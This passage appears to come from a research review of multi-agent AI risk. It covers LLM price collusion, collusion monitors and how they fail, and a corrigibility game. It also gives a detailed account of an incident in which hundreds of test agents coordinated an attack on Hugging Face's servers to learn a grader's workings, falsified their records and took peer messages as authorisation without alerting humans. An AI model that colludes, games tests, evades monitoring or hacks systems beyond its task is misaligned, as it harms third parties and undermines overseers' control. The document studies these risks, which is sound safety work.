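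They measured actions and conversation separately. For actions, they calculated how much better each agent could have done by choosing differently, and checked whether this shortfall was smaller for the pair than for its teammates. For conversation, another language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the conversation score by an average of 0.51 points. It had no detectable effect on the pair's advantage, which rose by an average of 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce. GPT-4.1-mini did gain an advantage in a longer follow-up, but Nakamura and colleagues had chosen it because it showed a large effect the first time.

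Even the conversation result needs careful interpretation. In one message that the audit presents as unprompted collusion, an agent suggests that the two avoid choosing the same task, as a good teammate would. The design also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra communication channel. The audit is better evidence that agents' actions can differ from what they say than that ordinary agents collude when they get the chance.

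### What would count as evidence?

Similar agents may charge similar prices because they reason alike, not because they are acting strategically toward one another. Lee found signs of this. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, far above the 2.05 that would have maximised the sellers' joint profit. Each seller in these markets earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium. This looks more like a correlated failure than a successful cartel. Once prices had settled, Claude and Gemini sellers cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time, so fear of retaliation does not easily explain the high prices.

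Changing what sellers can see is a better test. If prices fall when an agent can no longer see its rivals' prices, as they did in studies by Keppo and Bichler, the agents were probably responding to one another. Bichler and colleagues nonetheless avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Customers pay the same high price whatever its cause, but the cause affects who is liable and which remedy will work.

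An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of whether it is colluding. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), researchers altered a small DeepSeek model's internal activity to make it compete or collude. Depending on the alteration, it captured from 1% to 78% of the possible extra profit. A model reading its reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and none of seven judge models tracked the change. This shows that an agent's reasoning can look the same while its behaviour changes greatly, but because the intervention was artificial, it does not show that agents normally conceal collusion.

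The paper therefore argues that agents should have to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. Critics can reply that laboratory games leave out new competitors and changing conditions, and that people can also lawfully follow a rival's prices. The paper answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain, and that AI agents may not find it as hard. This answer is strongest for markets with few sellers and visible prices, where the experiments most often found high prices.

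### Preventing collusion

Questions 59 to 61 cover how to test for collusion, detect and prevent it, and train agents to avoid it. Telling agents not to collude works for some models but not others. It brought GPT-5-mini's prices close to cost in experiments by Keppo and colleagues, who note that firms may have little incentive to add such an instruction. The same kind of instruction raised the average price set by the small DeepSeek model in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* from 1.67 to 1.90 and lowered its profits, which left both buyers and sellers worse off. It worked better on GPT-5.4.

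Outside enforcement has also had mixed results. Fines from a "warden", played by the same DeepSeek model, made little difference. In *Institutional AI* (2026), a system enforced published rules while the market ran and kept a permanent log. Sellers then tended less to divide products among themselves than they did with no rules or with only a ban in the prompt.

Opus 5.5's refusals to join cartels in Vending-Bench Arena suggest that training can teach a model to avoid price-fixing. Altering the DeepSeek model's internal activity also brought its prices close to the competitive level, and this method still worked with three sellers and with a different family of models.

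Anwar and colleagues also proposed "watchdog" agents that look for collusion among other agents. Nakamura and colleagues tested one on pairs of agents they had told to collude. The watchdog read the private channel and reported suspicious messages to the whole team, which cut the pairs' average advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. Anwar and colleagues warn, however, that agents may eventually be able to communicate in ways no monitor can detect.

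A watchdog may also miss the same errors as the agents it watches. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. The watchdog in the Colosseum test worked even though it ran on the same model as the colluding pair. However, it only had to spot explicit agreements about who would take which task, not errors it would have made itself.

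## Group behaviour that no single agent shows

In subsection 2.6.3, Anwar and colleagues discuss emergent functionality, meaning abilities and behaviours that agents show only in groups. Price collusion is different, because each seller can also set a price alone. Agents may influence one another, through training or through what they read during a task, until feedback between them produces new abilities or behaviours. They may also combine their efforts to complete a task that none of them could complete alone.

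In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, producing a well-known feedback loop in which each side's progress gave the other a new problem to solve. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away. The researchers did not reward the agents for using tools.

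Anwar and colleagues warn that an ability that appears only in groups of agents may be dangerous. It also makes safety harder to assure, because tests of single agents may not reveal it. In question 58, they ask whether groups of language-model agents show emergent functionality or organise themselves, and which worrying abilities are more likely in groups. They also ask whether agents sharing a model encourages or inhibits such behaviour.

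Tests of single agents can miss a rare behaviour that becomes likely simply because many agents are running. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would try to contact others when stuck. A developer who tested 100 agents separately would have about a 1% chance of seeing this. If 20,000 agents ran at once, the chance that at least one would try is about 86%. The others would then only have to notice its message for contact to be made.

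### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. In each task, an agent has to obtain a hidden code by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. Some tasks appear to be impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined the records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' private reasoning.

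On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas on an internal software service that other agents used. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

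About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were trying to find out how OpenAI was grading the test. OpenAI later reported that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The effort was based on a mistaken belief that an automated grader would check how the agents got their hidden codes. Some agents had read about such a check in the paper that introduced the test, and they told the others. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the many agents that had already obtained their codes improperly could have submitted them and passed.

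In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares the agents to people in disasters, who improvise new channels when the usual ones fail. He points out that a group may coordinate well and still hold false beliefs or exceed its authority. These agents did all three, and the false belief spread through the same channel they used to coordinate.

### How the agents divided the work

Ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The new agent then began assigning work and came to coordinate hundreds of agents, although nobody had appointed it. While active, it sent about 10% of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Other agents specialised in following up leads, maintaining shared tools or passing on messages.

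The agents also developed rules that let them claim ownership of work, ask others to hold off, or veto proposals. In one case, a shared file vanished and its owner didn't respond. A teammate looked up how another agent had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file from its own copy. The owner later thanked it. But another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan, and agents sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause.

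Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart, before others copied the idea. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who they were. These cases suggest that sharing a model helped the agents to organise, since copies came up with the same conventions and quickly understood one another's messages. However, there was no group of agents running different models to compare them with.

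### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot learn what happens next. A group can learn this if one member goes ahead while others watch. The agents' research often depended on such volunteers, who ran experiments that could crash their run or make them fail. The main coordinator assigned recruiters to look for agents with little budget left.

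In one early case, an agent agreed to test something that might stop it permanently. It promised to report back but never did. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents concluded that it had stopped permanently and warned one another not to repeat the test.

Many volunteers gave up less than this suggests, because they believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing. One volunteer that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours, and apparently gave in when a peer argued the result would save hundreds of others. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment withdrew minutes before its own turn because it had decided the risk to its task was too high.

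Agents still often helped each other. They freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing. But agents seldom gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the grader or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 cited helping peers or strengthening the group. An AI model labelled these reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

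### What could a lone agent have done?

Wijk and colleagues judged that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the group's milestones, even if it had run for a very long time. The agents built altered versions of many test programs, learned part of how the grading worked, and found ways to falsify parts of their own records. They also built shared systems for internet access and monitoring interruptions. Most agents stopped abruptly on 12 July, before anyone could see whether their work would have fooled the kind of grader they imagined.

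No one tested this judgement by giving a lone agent the whole group's computing budget. The best argument for the judgement is that some of the information was available only to a group, since an agent could not have learned what happened after its own run ended, even with more time.

The scale of the incident is well established. When the investigators took 100 messages at random, they could link 99 to agents whose records they held. It is less certain how well the agents coordinated, because the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. The model made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and may have overstated their coordination.

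In a more controlled comparison, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Other agents each searched an assigned part of the code independently. With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

The group also used 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), while the independent agents used 6.5 million. The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. But roughly half of the group's finds were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search. Without those, the group's rate falls to about five, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. This figure may understate the group's efficiency because it still counts the tokens the group spent outside the core code.

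Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group missed nine that the independent agents found. The group's members built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, but unlike the independent agents, they were also free to choose where to look. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of communication from that of this freedom. A fairer test would give the independent agents the same choice and the same number of tokens.

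Anderson argues that coordination matters more in a real attack than in a search for separate flaws. Many agents can act before defenders respond, and one can tell another what to look for. Coordination can also hide harm. Attackers have split harmful work into parts that each looked harmless to the agent doing it.

### Did the group make its members worse?

The Hugging Face incident does not show individually safe agents failing together, because the agents generally found the message board while already looking for ways to cheat. Some had also learned to use improvised channels during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

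OpenAI had also left out safeguards it uses for customers. In later tests, adding the standard ChatGPT software and instructions cut the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Safeguards applied to each agent might therefore have prevented much of the harm.

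On one reading, the group only combined faults that its members already had. Each agent was trying to pass a test that it could not pass honestly, and through the board it got access that others had found. The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% once one of them had confirmed a way in. Copies of one model, facing the same problem and opportunity, might have chosen to join without peer pressure.

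The competing interpretation is that the group made its members behave worse. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent treated the message as authorisation. Some agents took questions about permission to the board instead of to people. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it did.

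But agents sometimes restrained one another. When one agent asked permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. Other agents refused to join the attack, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Anderson thinks the group made its members' faults worse, but accepts that agents already inclined to cheat may have been easier to influence. Each explanation may be right for some agents. To tell the two apart, researchers could give agents at the same point in the same task the same technical information, but let only some see that their peers were attacking. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report such a test.

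Even if the group only combined existing faults, a test of one agent might have revealed an agent looking for ways to cheat but missed the danger of hundreds of agents attacking another company. Simon describes a separate incident, beginning in May 2026, in which OpenAI agents doing web research also organised themselves, sharing answers on a dormant German-language programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names. The two incidents are not independent evidence, since the agents came from the same company, but the wiki incident did not involve a hacking test.

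Other research is mixed on whether being in a group makes agents behave worse. Anderson reports that Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same underlying model did as a single agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas spread between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to limit. Anderson suggests this may be partly because it is hard to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real group. The two findings are compatible, because a group could also act badly when each member handles only part of a decision, even if no bad idea spreads.

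Anderson also predicts that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because agents with demanding goals need more help. The July incident fits only part of this prediction. Agents looked for help when they were stuck, but the group's goal was still to pass a test.

### Safe to switch off alone, but not together

A clearer case for the agenda's claim comes from a theoretical paper, *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), which studies corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The paper starts from a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action.

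Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to a person, and the agent does not know which. Acting and switching off are both worth 0 on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 5 on average, because a reliable person approves the action only when it is good. The agent's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to defer.

People also make mistakes, which weakens that reason. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that β measures how error-prone the person is. The agent then prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

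|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With σ = 2 and β = 1, it defers as long as the expected value lies between −2 and 2. If the person is twice as error-prone, the range shrinks to between −1 and 1.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate what a second agent can change. Two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks, and both systems detect the same threat. The table lists system A's payoff first and system B's second.

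| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A is corrigible on its own. The same is true of B. But if B acts, A gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. It is therefore an equilibrium for both systems to act without approval, even though each would wait if it were alone.

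Both systems waiting is also an equilibrium, and a better one for both. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if even one equilibrium includes an agent that strictly prefers not to wait. The example therefore shows that individual corrigibility doesn't guarantee group corrigibility, but it doesn't show that the group will misbehave. If B will either act or wait, acting is better for A only if A thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to act.

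Agrawal and colleagues also find that a group is corrigible whenever each agent is, provided that two actions taken together are worth exactly the sum of their separate values. They call this result "knife-edge" because it can fail once the actions help or hinder each other, as two countries' responses to one cyberattack probably would. In their example, each country could remove the danger by convincing the other that its system will wait.
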